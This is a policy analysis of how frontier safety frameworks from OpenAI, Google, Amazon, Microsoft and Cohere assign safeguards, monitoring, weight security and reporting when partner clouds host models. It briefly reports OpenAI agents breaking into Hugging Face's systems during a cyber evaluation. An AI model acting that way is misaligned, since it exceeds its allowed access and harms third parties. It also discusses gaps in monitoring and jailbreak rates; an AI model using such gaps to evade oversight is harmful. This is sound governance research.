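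The example about changed deployment conditions is the most useful one for partner clouds, because OpenAI's models often reach them after a first-party launch. GPT-6 Astra, for example, became generally available on Bedrock five days after OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026. If the original Safeguards Report relied on OpenAI reading suspicious prompts and banning accounts, it would not describe the safeguards on Bedrock, where AWS holds the prompts and controls the accounts, and OpenAI would need to revise it. If the report already covered Bedrock, or relied mainly on the model's own refusals, OpenAI could reasonably leave it unchanged. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies, because under version 2 OpenAI promises to publish information about safeguards but not the reports themselves.

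Fine-tuning is a clearer trigger because OpenAI names it. If a model first became available for fine-tuning on a partner cloud, OpenAI would have to consider whether its earlier reports still applied.

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study.

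The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions about deployment and can act without the group, though the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI would therefore handle internally any dispute over whether a cloud sale counts as deployment.

### The High and Critical rules

A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by giving novices meaningful help to make known biological weapons. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk before it deploys a High model. It sets no numerical limit for this, so the Safety Advisory Group has to use its judgment.

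The detailed requirements vary by category:

| Category at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against the model acting harmfully by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

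OpenAI requires the security controls during development, before the model is deployed. For a model that is High only in self-improvement, the table lists no other safeguards, although the general rule about minimising risk before deployment still applies. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category.

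A model reaches the Critical level when it creates a qualitatively new kind of threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. These extra duties begin before the model leaves OpenAI. A cloud sale must pass the same test as at High, that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but the risk is greater.

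In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, which included better protection and encryption of the weights. On 1 September, OpenAI classified the model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It launched Astra two days later, while version 2 of the framework was still in force.

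Readers therefore have to consult OpenAI's posts about Astra, as well as the framework, to learn which safeguards it considered adequate at Critical. In one post, OpenAI distinguished between products. If a monitor pauses a task that may involve unauthorised action, a user of ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) may be able to review the action and continue, while on "other surfaces like the API, the task will stop". Bedrock resembles an API to a customer, but OpenAI did not mention partner clouds. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that this monitoring covered all tool-using requests in "our external deployment of Astra", which also leaves unclear whether partner clouds are included.

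### Safeguards in the model and safeguards in the service

In the annexes to version 2, OpenAI groups protections against misuse under three claims it might make about a deployment. The claims are that users cannot get dangerous help ("robustness"), that OpenAI or someone else will catch misuse in time ("usage monitoring"), and that the people with access will not misuse it ("trust-based access"). Another annex covers models that might cause harm by themselves. The groups do not quite separate safeguards that are part of the weights from those that depend on someone operating the service, which is the distinction that matters for partner clouds.

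| Safeguard | What it depends on | If the partner runs the service |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse; removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data | The weights | It goes wherever the weights go |
| Activation steering, which alters the model's internal processing as it answers | Software used during inference | The partner must run software that includes it |
| Monitoring prompts, answers and patterns of use; blocking; human review | Access to traffic and records | The partner must do this or give OpenAI access |
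| Bans, identity checks and rate limits | Control over customers' accounts | The partner must enforce them, even if OpenAI sets the rules |
| Sandboxes, limited credentials and human approval of an agent's actions | Control of the system around the model | The partner or the customer must set them up |

OpenAI's headings can mislead. For example, OpenAI lists activation steering under robustness, next to refusal training, but steering works only while the software that applies it is running.

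Evidence that safeguards work is also harder to collect on a partner's service. OpenAI suggests measuring how many jailbreaks it finds through monitoring, how quickly it patches them, and how well its human monitoring teams perform in production. It can collect these figures on its own API, but for a partner's service it would need data from the partner or would have to assume that misuse is much the same there. That assumption is risky because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to choose the channel with the weakest monitoring. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but on a partner's service, the partner may be the only one with that evidence.

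OpenAI presents all of these as illustrations, not as a checklist. It needs to address every plausible known route to severe harm with "one or more" of the claims, so in principle it could rely on robustness alone for a partner cloud. Its results for Astra suggest that this would be difficult. *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, so the remaining 8.5% is not the failure rate in ordinary use, but the policy is meant to stop determined attackers. OpenAI described its approach as a combination of refusals, classifiers and later detection.

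Trust-based access could fill part of the gap. Amazon used this kind of safeguard when it opened GPT-5.6 Cyber on Bedrock only to eligible customers. The safeguard's value depends on how well someone checks eligibility, and version 2 of the framework has no rule on whether a partner may do the checking.

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not mention Microsoft, Azure, resellers or cloud partners of any kind. Its closest provision is a promise, among the security controls, to keep vetting and monitoring "third-party suppliers". AWS is a supplier of computing, but the promise is about keeping compromised hardware and software out of OpenAI's systems. It would be a stretch to treat it as a rule for a company that receives OpenAI's weights and sells access to them.

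### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework after two events in the summer of 2026. In July, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This was followed by the finding that Astra might be Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI committed to revising the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. It also wanted the framework to better reflect the environments in which future models operate.

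A partner's cloud is one such environment, but most of the post concerns OpenAI's research systems. The revision could still clarify who runs safeguards on a partner's service, though OpenAI did not promise that. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described the existing document as mostly dating from December 2023. That is misleading, at least on deployment, because OpenAI had already removed its 2023 definition of deployment.

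Version 2 was the latest known version of the Preparedness Framework as of mid-October 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify these practices, but the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, and it describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

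OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives the clearest recent account of what the company means by external deployment. It divides a model's life into three stages. In research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, models "become available to people and organizations more broadly". OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

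This description suits partner clouds better than the example in version 2 about models that OpenAI plans to deploy externally. It specifies who can use the model but not who makes it available. A business that buys GPT through Bedrock is an organisation outside OpenAI to which the model has become available. The words "more broadly" could mean a wide release, which would exclude a private preview for a few companies. More likely they mean beyond OpenAI's own employees, because the post has no separate stage for limited releases, and a preview customer does not fit under research or internal deployment.

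The post is evidence of how OpenAI uses the term, but it does not amend the framework. OpenAI also wrote that it monitors frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings. A setting can therefore count as external deployment without OpenAI monitoring it.

### Applying the test case to OpenAI

In OpenAI's version of the test case, the model is High in biology and generally available, but only on the partner's cloud.

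The phrase "we plan to deploy" could cover any frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, including through a partner, or only services that OpenAI launches itself. The broad reading, which would require OpenAI to assess the model, is much stronger. It matches the ordinary meaning of the words and OpenAI's description of external deployment in November, while the narrow reading would let OpenAI avoid testing a dangerous model by choosing a different seller. Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI might have to test the model during development, because version 2 also covers models that forecasts suggest could pose a severe risk before external deployment.

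The same reasoning applies to deployment safeguards, where the text supports the broad reading more strongly than Anthropic's current policy does. OpenAI must identify how severe harm could occur "for the given deployment" and decide whether the safeguards are sufficient for that deployment. If the deployment is a service on a partner's cloud, an analysis of ChatGPT is not enough. The narrow reading would apply the rule only to services OpenAI controls and leave the partner to protect its own. Even the broad reading does not determine who runs the safeguards. OpenAI could require the partner to monitor customers or argue that refusals and careful selection of customers are enough. Version 2 allows either approach if the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership are satisfied.

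It is less clear whether OpenAI must secure copies of the weights that a cloud partner holds. OpenAI lists the practices it will require "for High capability models", a phrase that could cover every copy of the model. The list includes physical security for data centres and strict limits on access, both of which matter wherever the weights are. But other items are plainly about OpenAI itself: its employees must use managed devices, its leadership receives the results of security assessments, and its testers probe its "corporate, research, and product systems". If the list applies only to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI can comply by protecting its own copy while the partner follows its own rules.

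The Safeguards Report makes that reading hard to defend fully. For each route to severe harm that OpenAI identifies in a deployment, it must have matching security controls and safeguards, and theft of the partner's copy of the model is an obvious route. OpenAI should therefore at least have to explain internally what protects that copy. This does not mean that the partner must adopt every control on OpenAI's list. Version 2 does not require a contract that would oblige it to, although OpenAI may have separate rules for partners' data centres.

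OpenAI promises to publish its results for "major deployments", a term it does not define. It must report the scope of testing, the capability results and its reasons for deployment, and for a model beyond High it must also describe the safeguards. The term could be read broadly, so that it covers opening a High model to every customer of a large cloud, or narrowly, so that it covers only OpenAI's own launches or whatever OpenAI considers major. The broad reading fits general availability better, but a private preview on a partner's cloud could easily not count as "major", even though it is external deployment.

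OpenAI made a firmer commitment in a companion post from the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying it would continue to publish its findings "with each frontier model release". This wording drops the word "major" and implies publication at the time of release. A model sold only through a partner would still be a frontier model release. Version 2 itself, however, sets no deadline. It also allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it publishes where necessary, for example to protect intellectual property or safety, so a public report could describe the safeguards without identifying which of them the partner runs.

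## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops Gemini, follows Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which has gone through four versions since May 2024. In February 2025, Google required internal approval only before "general availability deployment", which left out previews. Since September 2025 it has required approval before any "external deployment" of a model above the framework's thresholds, and in April 2026 it defined that term as a release to entities outside Google. This definition covers release through a partner's cloud more clearly than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's current framework. But Google promises the public less than either company, because its framework does not require it to publish findings.

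### The trigger in four versions

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out the company's first Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and tied testing to training rather than to launches. Google aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model reached the warning point before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps to ensure that no model at a CCL was deployed without them. The framework did not define deployment, but the word covered at least some internal use, since Google wrote of "large-scale internal deployments".

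Google had not yet decided which safeguards went with which CCL. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, complained that the document contained no commitments and never used the word "commit". The post is right about the word, but its complaint about the substance is a little harsh given what Google wrote about putting deployment on hold.

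Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) called for a safety case for every model that reached a misuse CCL. A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. In version 1.0, Google had listed it only under one of four illustrative levels of safeguards. Under version 2.0, Google could proceed with "general availability deployment" only after a governance body had found the safety case adequate for each CCL the model had reached. A footnote limited the term to public releases intended for production use, with no significant restrictions on who could use the model or for what. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which announced the version, repeats the condition. Google still had to develop safeguards for any model that reached a CCL, whatever the type of launch, but it could open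 a limited release before the governance body had ruled on them.

Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) dropped the phrase "general availability" and applied the approval rule to "external deployments", without defining the term. Google also promised a risk assessment "for the first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, changed "for" to "prior to" and added a glossary that defines external deployment.

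| Version | When Google tests | What must wait for safeguards against misuse | Definition of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | By growth in compute and time spent fine-tuning | Deployment | None |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | "Regularly" | General availability deployment | In a footnote |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | For the first external deployment | External deployment | None |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Before the first external deployment | External deployment | In the glossary |

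For a cloud sale, the most important parts of the version 3.1 update are the glossary and the extra detail on risk management, because they contain the definition of external deployment and an exemption from testing. Outside summaries mostly focus on other changes. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk) lists a new lower tier of thresholds and a higher security standard as the two main changes. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) classes the glossary and the risk management detail as editorial changes.

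Version 3.1 was still the newest edition on 23 September 2026, as Rijo noted. It also appears to have applied to Google's next flagship model, because Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assessed the model against the lower tier of thresholds that version 3.1 introduced.

### From assessment to approval in version 3.1

Google now defines external deployments as "model releases to entities outside of Google". These range from general public releases to "low-risk external deployments", which are small, private releases to particular groups or organisations. Internal deployments are releases restricted to Google employees. A bank that uses Gemini through any cloud is an entity outside Google, whichever company it has a contract with, so this definition doesn't raise the doubts that "publicly deployed" does in Anthropic's policy.

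The first step is a critical capability assessment, which measures how close a model is to Google's thresholds in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI research and misalignment combined. The thresholds include the CCLs, for severe harm, and the newer Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for significant but less than severe harm. Google runs this assessment before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the added capability could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risks.

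Making an unchanged model available on another cloud therefore does not call for a new capability assessment. The safeguards around the model may change, though, and Google addresses those at the next stage.

If a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google develops safeguards for its external deployments. The examples in version 3.1 include training the model to refuse, monitoring, account moderation, patching jailbreaks and checking users' identities. Google then estimates the residual risk with these safeguards in place, and adds a safety case if the model has reached a CCL. It can take the size of the deployment into account, because a small private release may be much less risky than a public one. It can also consider competitors' models, and may conclude that its own release adds little risk if an equally capable but less well protected model is already publicly available. This would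 count in favour of adding Gemini to a partner cloud that already sells such a model.

Finally, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, and external deployments may take place only after that decision. Google does not identify the function, though in version 2.0 it named three internal councils that could review its response when a model neared a CCL. Google also made its conditions for accepting a model firmer, introducing them with "if, for example" in version 3.0 and with only "if" in version 3.1.

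A small change in the approval test also matters for cloud sales. Google must now judge the added likelihood of harm "from the proposed external deployment", a phrase missing from version 3.0. A service on another company's cloud seems to be a separate proposed deployment, with its own monitoring and customers. The better reading is that a model above a misuse threshold needs a new judgment before it goes there, even if Google has already approved it for the Gemini app. Google could argue that one approval can cover several channels, and the text does not forbid this, provided the review considered them all.

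The rules on deployment safeguards against misuse apply only to external deployment. Google's staff can keep using a model without these safeguards even if it could help make a biological weapon, because Google considers its ordinary controls on employees, such as background checks and access restrictions, sufficient. The rules for AI research and misalignment also cover high-risk internal uses, such as automating AI research.

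### The exemption for low-risk releases

In a footnote, Google allows itself to skip the capability assessment for low-risk external deployments, "e.g. to a small number of trusted testers". The governance function must first determine that the residual risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This exception seems reasonable for a handful of testers who have signed confidentiality agreements.

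The glossary defines "low-risk" by the size and privacy of the release, not by how dangerous the model is or what its users can do with it. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a limited release can still give users a potentially dangerous model. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld the model from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It gave access to vetted cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program, and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) described that access as free of guardrails.

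A private release to selected security organisations fits the glossary's wording well if the programme is small. But The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google’s new AI model to hunt security* explains that Google restricted Argon because of its advanced hacking abilities. If the release were called "low-risk", that would be because of who had access. The real protection is the footnote's condition, which would require Google to accept the risk of giving these users a model at the cyber CCL.

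Google may not have relied on the exemption. Its safety report covers both the Fairwind Program and an assessment under the framework. The report came out after the first release, but Google may have finished the assessment before then. thezvi notes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's summary of the results could not rule out several thresholds. Google planned to open Argon next to paying API customers and to subscribers of its most expensive consumer plan, Google AI Ultra. Neither group is small or private, so the exemption could not cover that step.

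### Launch stages on Vertex AI

Google both develops Gemini and runs the cloud, so Vertex AI is a first-party surface for Gemini, and no other company could take over any of the four duties there. The trigger for Gemini on Vertex therefore depends entirely on the kind of release. Claude on the same platform falls outside the framework, which concerns Google's own models.

Google Cloud previews can be private or public. Google offers them mainly for testing and treats only generally available products as ready for production. Google has also used the label "experimental" for an earlier public stage of some Gemini models.

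| Stage on Vertex AI | General availability deployment under version 2.0? | External deployment under version 3.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Private preview for a few invited companies | No | Yes, and probably low-risk |
| Experimental release or public preview, open to paying customers | Probably not | Yes, and too open to be low-risk |
| General availability | Yes, unless Google imposes significant restrictions | Yes |

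The middle row, public preview, is the most important. Anyone with an account can usually pay to use a public preview, and customers do build products on them. A preview falls outside version 2.0's definition only because Google does not intend it for production use. A critic could have argued that charging for a model and advertising it for real work shows that Google does intend production use, whatever the label. The argument has some force, but the definition depended on Google's intent, and Google was the one applying it.

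Version 3.1 now bases both testing and approval on external deployment. A Gemini preview open to paying customers counts as external deployment, even though it is not general availability. Google can still choose when to call a product generally available, but that choice no longer affects whether the framework's duties apply.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The gap between these terms became a subject of public debate in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March, while version 2.0 of the framework was in force, and opened it to free users of the Gemini app within days. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google made the model generally available in June.

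Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, gave Google's explanation to TechCrunch in early April. She said the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback before the production launch. She also said Google had already carried out safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Her description of the release as experimental is hard to reconcile with its availability to everyone who used the free app.

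In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its AI Seoul Summit commitments in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They treated the model as deployed once the public could use it. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model, but acknowledged that the institute had received access only after the March release.

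The critics used the more natural meaning of "deployment", while Google's explanation matched the narrower term in its own framework. But even under the critics' definition, version 2.0 would have given them little support. Its approval rule applied only to models that had reached a CCL, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none, although it had passed the warning threshold for one of the cyber CCLs. Google also did not promise in version 2.0 to publish a model card at any stage. The critics based their accusation on the Seoul commitments, which include promises of public transparency.

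Under version 3.1, the March release would have been the model's first external deployment, so Google would have had to assess the model beforehand. If the model had reached a misuse threshold, Google would also have needed approval before giving the public access. Version 3.1 would still have allowed Google to publish the model card three weeks late.

### Gemini outside Google's own cloud

In August 2025, Google also made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which customers install in their own data centres with no connection to Google or the internet. The same month, Oracle announced that it would sell Gemini through its cloud by connecting to Vertex AI.

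The Oracle arrangement is clearly an external deployment under version 3.1. It changes little, because Google still runs inference and can apply the same classifiers as on Vertex. However, Oracle manages the accounts, so Google may need Oracle's help to identify or suspend an abusive customer.

The air-gapped version is also a deployment, since Google has supplied the model to an outside organisation. Google's safeguards are harder to apply there. Refusals trained into the model still work, and the customer can run any monitoring software Google supplies. But Google cannot monitor traffic that stays on the customer's network or identify and suspend users, and its fix for a jailbreak takes effect only when the customer installs an update. Google says it may revise its risk assessments as a result of "post-market monitoring", but an air-gapped customer would have to send it that information.

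The framework leaves Google room to accept weaker monitoring when it deploys a model to a government agency with a few hundred vetted employees, because Google can take into account that the deployment is small and private. If the model's first release were to such an agency, Google might even use the low-risk exemption, but a Gemini model would normally have already been assessed for an earlier release.

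It is less clear whether Google's security commitments cover models hosted elsewhere. In version 3.1, Google writes that "security infrastructure at Google" undergoes penetration testing, and that it protects models using its own common security infrastructure. Neither statement describes machines on a customer's premises or in a partner's data centre. If these statements set the limits of the security duty, a copy held outside Google's infrastructure would not be covered.

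The Frontier Safety Framework probably doesn't limit its security requirements to weights held on Google's own systems. Its acceptance rule for a model above a misuse threshold requires that Google has applied security measures "to the model weights" at the recommended level, or has otherwise judged the security adequate. The rule doesn't mention where the weights are. Google's reason for it also applies to every copy, because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards trained into the model. The framework's sentence about penetration testing describes how Google checks its own systems and doesn't cover how it would check someone else's.

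Meeting Google's recommended security level outside Google would take substantial cooperation from whoever hosts the model. For dangerous CBRN, cyber and manipulation abilities, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which starts from the second of five security levels devised by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Possible additions include teams dedicated to insider threats, background checks on staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock incident response. A large cloud company may already do all of this, but a hospital with its own server room may not. Google could compensate with sealed or encrypted hardware and judge the result adequate, with no duty to explain that judgment to anyone outside the company.

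### The test case under Google's wording

Suppose a Google model reaches the CBRN critical capability level (CCL), meaning it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm at a severe scale. Google doesn't offer the model on Vertex, AI Studio or the Gemini app, but another cloud company runs it and sells access to all its customers. Google does not sell Gemini this way today.

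Google would have to assess the model before giving it to a cloud company. The company is outside Google, so the handover counts as an external release even if no customer has used the model yet. Google might claim the low-risk exemption by describing the handover as a private release to one organisation. That argument would be weak because the company would receive the model in order to sell it to the public. The exemption would also still require Google to accept the risk on the assumption that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL).

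The rule on safeguards applies just as clearly, and the governance function must approve a safety case for this release. The glossary describes deployment mitigations as measures "we implement", meaning Google, but on this service the partner would operate the classifiers and suspend accounts. On a strict reading, Google could count only measures it had carried out itself, such as refusal training, and would have to show that these were enough. It is more sensible to let Google count safeguards that the partner has agreed to run. The safety case would then depend on how well the partner runs them, but version 3.1 does not require Google to secure that performance by contract or to verify it.

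The acceptance rule suggests that Google must make sure the partner's copy of the weights is adequately secured. The evidence is weaker than for assessment, because the glossary again uses the phrase "we implement" for measures, and Google can rely on its own judgment that the partner's security is good enough. Google would still have to make that judgment before approving the release. OpenAI's framework has much the same effect through its internal Safeguards Report.

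Version 3.1 of the framework contains almost nothing on public reporting. Google "aims" to share information with government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and "may also consider" telling other organisations. A model that has passed the approval process should not fit that description, since Google will have judged its remaining risk acceptable. Google could therefore sell the model in the test case without publishing a safety report, although its actual practice goes much further. thezvi puts the Argon safety report at 217 pages.

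## The frameworks of cloud companies and other developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave some doubt about who must run the safeguards when another company hosts their models. Two hosts, Amazon and Microsoft, have each published their own framework, but these cover only models that the host develops itself, with one narrow exception at Microsoft. Google's framework likewise doesn't cover Claude when Google hosts it.

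### Whose models the hosts' frameworks cover

In its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon promises not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The phrase "developed by Amazon" also appears in the framework's statement of purpose and its rules on testing. The main text does not mention the third-party models that Amazon hosts. The document is undated but goes back to around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and no newer version is known.

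Amazon does not define deployment. It writes in one place that a model above a threshold "will not be publicly deployed" without safeguards, and in another that it will not "deploy" such a model at all. The difference could matter for a private preview of one of Amazon's own models, but it does not matter for Claude or GPT on Bedrock, which Amazon did not develop.

Two passages are not limited to Amazon's own models. Amazon promises to publish safety information "in connection with the launch of a frontier AI model", and its threat teams are working on ways to track attackers who try to subvert "security measures surrounding AI models". Read alone, either passage could cover Claude on Bedrock. But the first appears among rules for Amazon's own models and the second in a list of work in progress, so inferring a duty to report on GPT-6 Astra from them would be a stretch.

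In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a report to the OECD, Amazon calls itself "both a developer and deployer of AI", but it restricts the report to Nova, the model family it develops. According to eWEEK's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), Amazon is reportedly scaling back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier model. Amazon's frontier safety framework would apply to the new model too, but it does not cover the other developers' models that Amazon keeps adding to Bedrock.

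Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, last revised in February 2026, is separate from the OpenAI compliance document of the same title. Microsoft twice describes it as governing "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The word "development" excludes GPT on Azure, even if some people call that first-party, because OpenAI develops GPT.

Another sentence in the same document is broader. Microsoft runs its first round of tests, which look for early signs of dangerous capabilities, on "any model that is in scope" of frontier-model laws such as California's. The sentence doesn't specify whose model. Read literally, it means Microsoft would have to test GPT on Azure. But the tests begin during pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, and OpenAI does the pre-training for GPT. Microsoft also has a separate rule for some third-party models, which would be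 pointless if the general rule already covered them all.

The exception is that separate rule, under which Microsoft runs the tests when it "substantially fine-tunes" a first- or third-party model, meaning that it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the base model. If Microsoft does not know the base model's figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), or about 3.3 × 10^24. Fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power, so Microsoft could adapt GPT for one of its products without coming near the threshold. The rule does not cover fine-tuning by Azure customers.

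Microsoft's framework does not define deployment either. Its security rules assume that Microsoft "operates the infrastructure on which its models will be trained and deployed". This is true on Azure, but it would not be true if Microsoft sold its models through AWS, and the framework has no rule for that case.

Hosted models may fall under Microsoft's wider AI governance programme, which applies to all models and systems "developed and deployed by Microsoft". GPT on Azure is covered only if "and" means "or", because Microsoft runs the model but did not develop it. Microsoft has since reorganised the internal standard behind the programme around models, platform services and applications, according to *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise* (Lagonsin, 2026). Rules for hosting would fit under platform services, but a general standard for responsible AI is not a promise to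 apply stronger safeguards when a hosted model crosses a capability threshold.

Google's framework covers only Google's own models, so it does not apply to the company's sale of Claude on Vertex AI, although that sale would otherwise fit Google's definition of external deployment.

### The four duties for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock

GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock is a useful example because OpenAI rates the model Critical for cyber capability but AWS runs it. The table shows the better-supported reading of each framework.

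| Duty | OpenAI's framework | Amazon's framework | What neither framework assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | OpenAI must test it before external deployment | Does not apply | Nothing significant |
| Apply deployment safeguards | OpenAI must judge that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk on Bedrock | Does not apply | Running classifiers, monitoring customers and suspending accounts there |
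| Secure the weights | OpenAI must protect its own copy and should account internally for theft of AWS's copy | Does not apply | Protecting AWS's copy from day to day |
| Report publicly | OpenAI must publish results if this is a "major" deployment | Does not apply | Reporting on a release that OpenAI does not consider major |

No duty falls under both frameworks, except possibly on Azure. There, OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks could both cover assessment, but only if Microsoft fine-tuned GPT heavily enough to trigger the exception in its own framework.

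AWS's copy of Astra presumably benefits from the general security practices that Amazon describes in an appendix, so the table does not mean that AWS leaves the model unprotected. Amazon allows only screened staff into its data centres, keeps records of physical access for at least ten years, and denies engineers privileged access to services they neither build nor operate. But Amazon presents these as existing practices, and its promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold covers only models it develops.

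If Amazon's next model were as good at hacking as Astra, Amazon's framework would require extra safeguards for its own model but not for Astra, even if both ran in the same building.

The frameworks also have weak provisions for passing information back to the developer. AWS may be the first to notice a new jailbreak against Astra, since it handles the traffic. Amazon promises to share threat patterns with other developers through industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, "where appropriate". That could help OpenAI, but Amazon sets no deadline and makes no specific commitment to the developers whose models it hosts.

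### What a contract could settle

OpenAI and Amazon could fill most of these gaps in their contract. For example, it could:

- list the classifiers that AWS must run, and how soon it must install an updated one;
- give one company the final decision on suspending a customer;
- set a security standard for AWS's copy of the weights and let OpenAI audit it;
- require AWS to tell OpenAI about a theft or a serious jailbreak within a fixed time;
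- allow OpenAI to withdraw the model if the safeguards fail.

In some ways a contract would be better than a framework, because OpenAI could enforce it in court, whereas a company can rewrite its own voluntary policy. But contracts can also restrict safeguards. Microsoft writes that it weighs safety and security against legal and privacy considerations, and looks for measures that comply with "existing law and contractual agreements". If a host has promised customers not to read their prompts, it may be unable to offer a developer full monitoring.

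Outsiders usually can't check what safeguards a developer and its cloud host have agreed on, because companies rarely publish these commercial agreements and none of the frameworks requires them to. Cloud platforms do publish terms of use, but those mainly bind the customer. So a reader who finds no public rule about safeguards on Bedrock can't tell whether a private one exists.

Microsoft (2023) publicly described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in its response to the UK government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, two years before any company published a frontier safety framework.

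The phrase "downstream deployment" suggests that a model could need a review before Microsoft used it, even if OpenAI had already released it. So a developer and a host can share the duty to assess a model, and at least one pair did. However, the evidence is Microsoft's own short description, and neither company's current framework mentions the board.

### Cohere: monitoring by the customer

Cohere sells language models to businesses, which often install them on their own machines. Version 1.0 of its framework, from February 2025, is unusually clear about who monitors use. Where Cohere has "direct visibility" into how people use its models, it watches for malicious prompts and cuts off abusive accounts (Cohere, 2025). When customers install a model privately or use it on "third-party managed platforms", Cohere works with them to ensure they recognise "their responsibility for implementing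 appropriate monitoring controls".

Cohere's answer is clearer than Anthropic's, OpenAI's or Google's, but not very reassuring for partner clouds. On a service like Bedrock, the cloud company runs inference, yet Cohere's sentence gives it no role and leaves monitoring to the customer. That works when a bank is checking what its employees do, but not when the customer is the attacker. Cohere considers that kind of misuse unlikely in its market, and rates the likelihood of someone using its model to write malware as low because companies typically control what staff do with internal tools. This assumption is reasonable for a bank that has negotiated an installation with Cohere, but much less so for a cloud platform open to new accounts.

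In a private installation, the customer receives nearly the whole system. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview*, the software package includes storage for the models and the programs that serve them and handle requests. Cohere has no access to the customer's data or computing environment. Outside testers try to break into the package before significant releases, and Cohere later supplies security fixes. The customer also chooses between "Safety Modes", which set how strictly the model avoids subjects such as violence.

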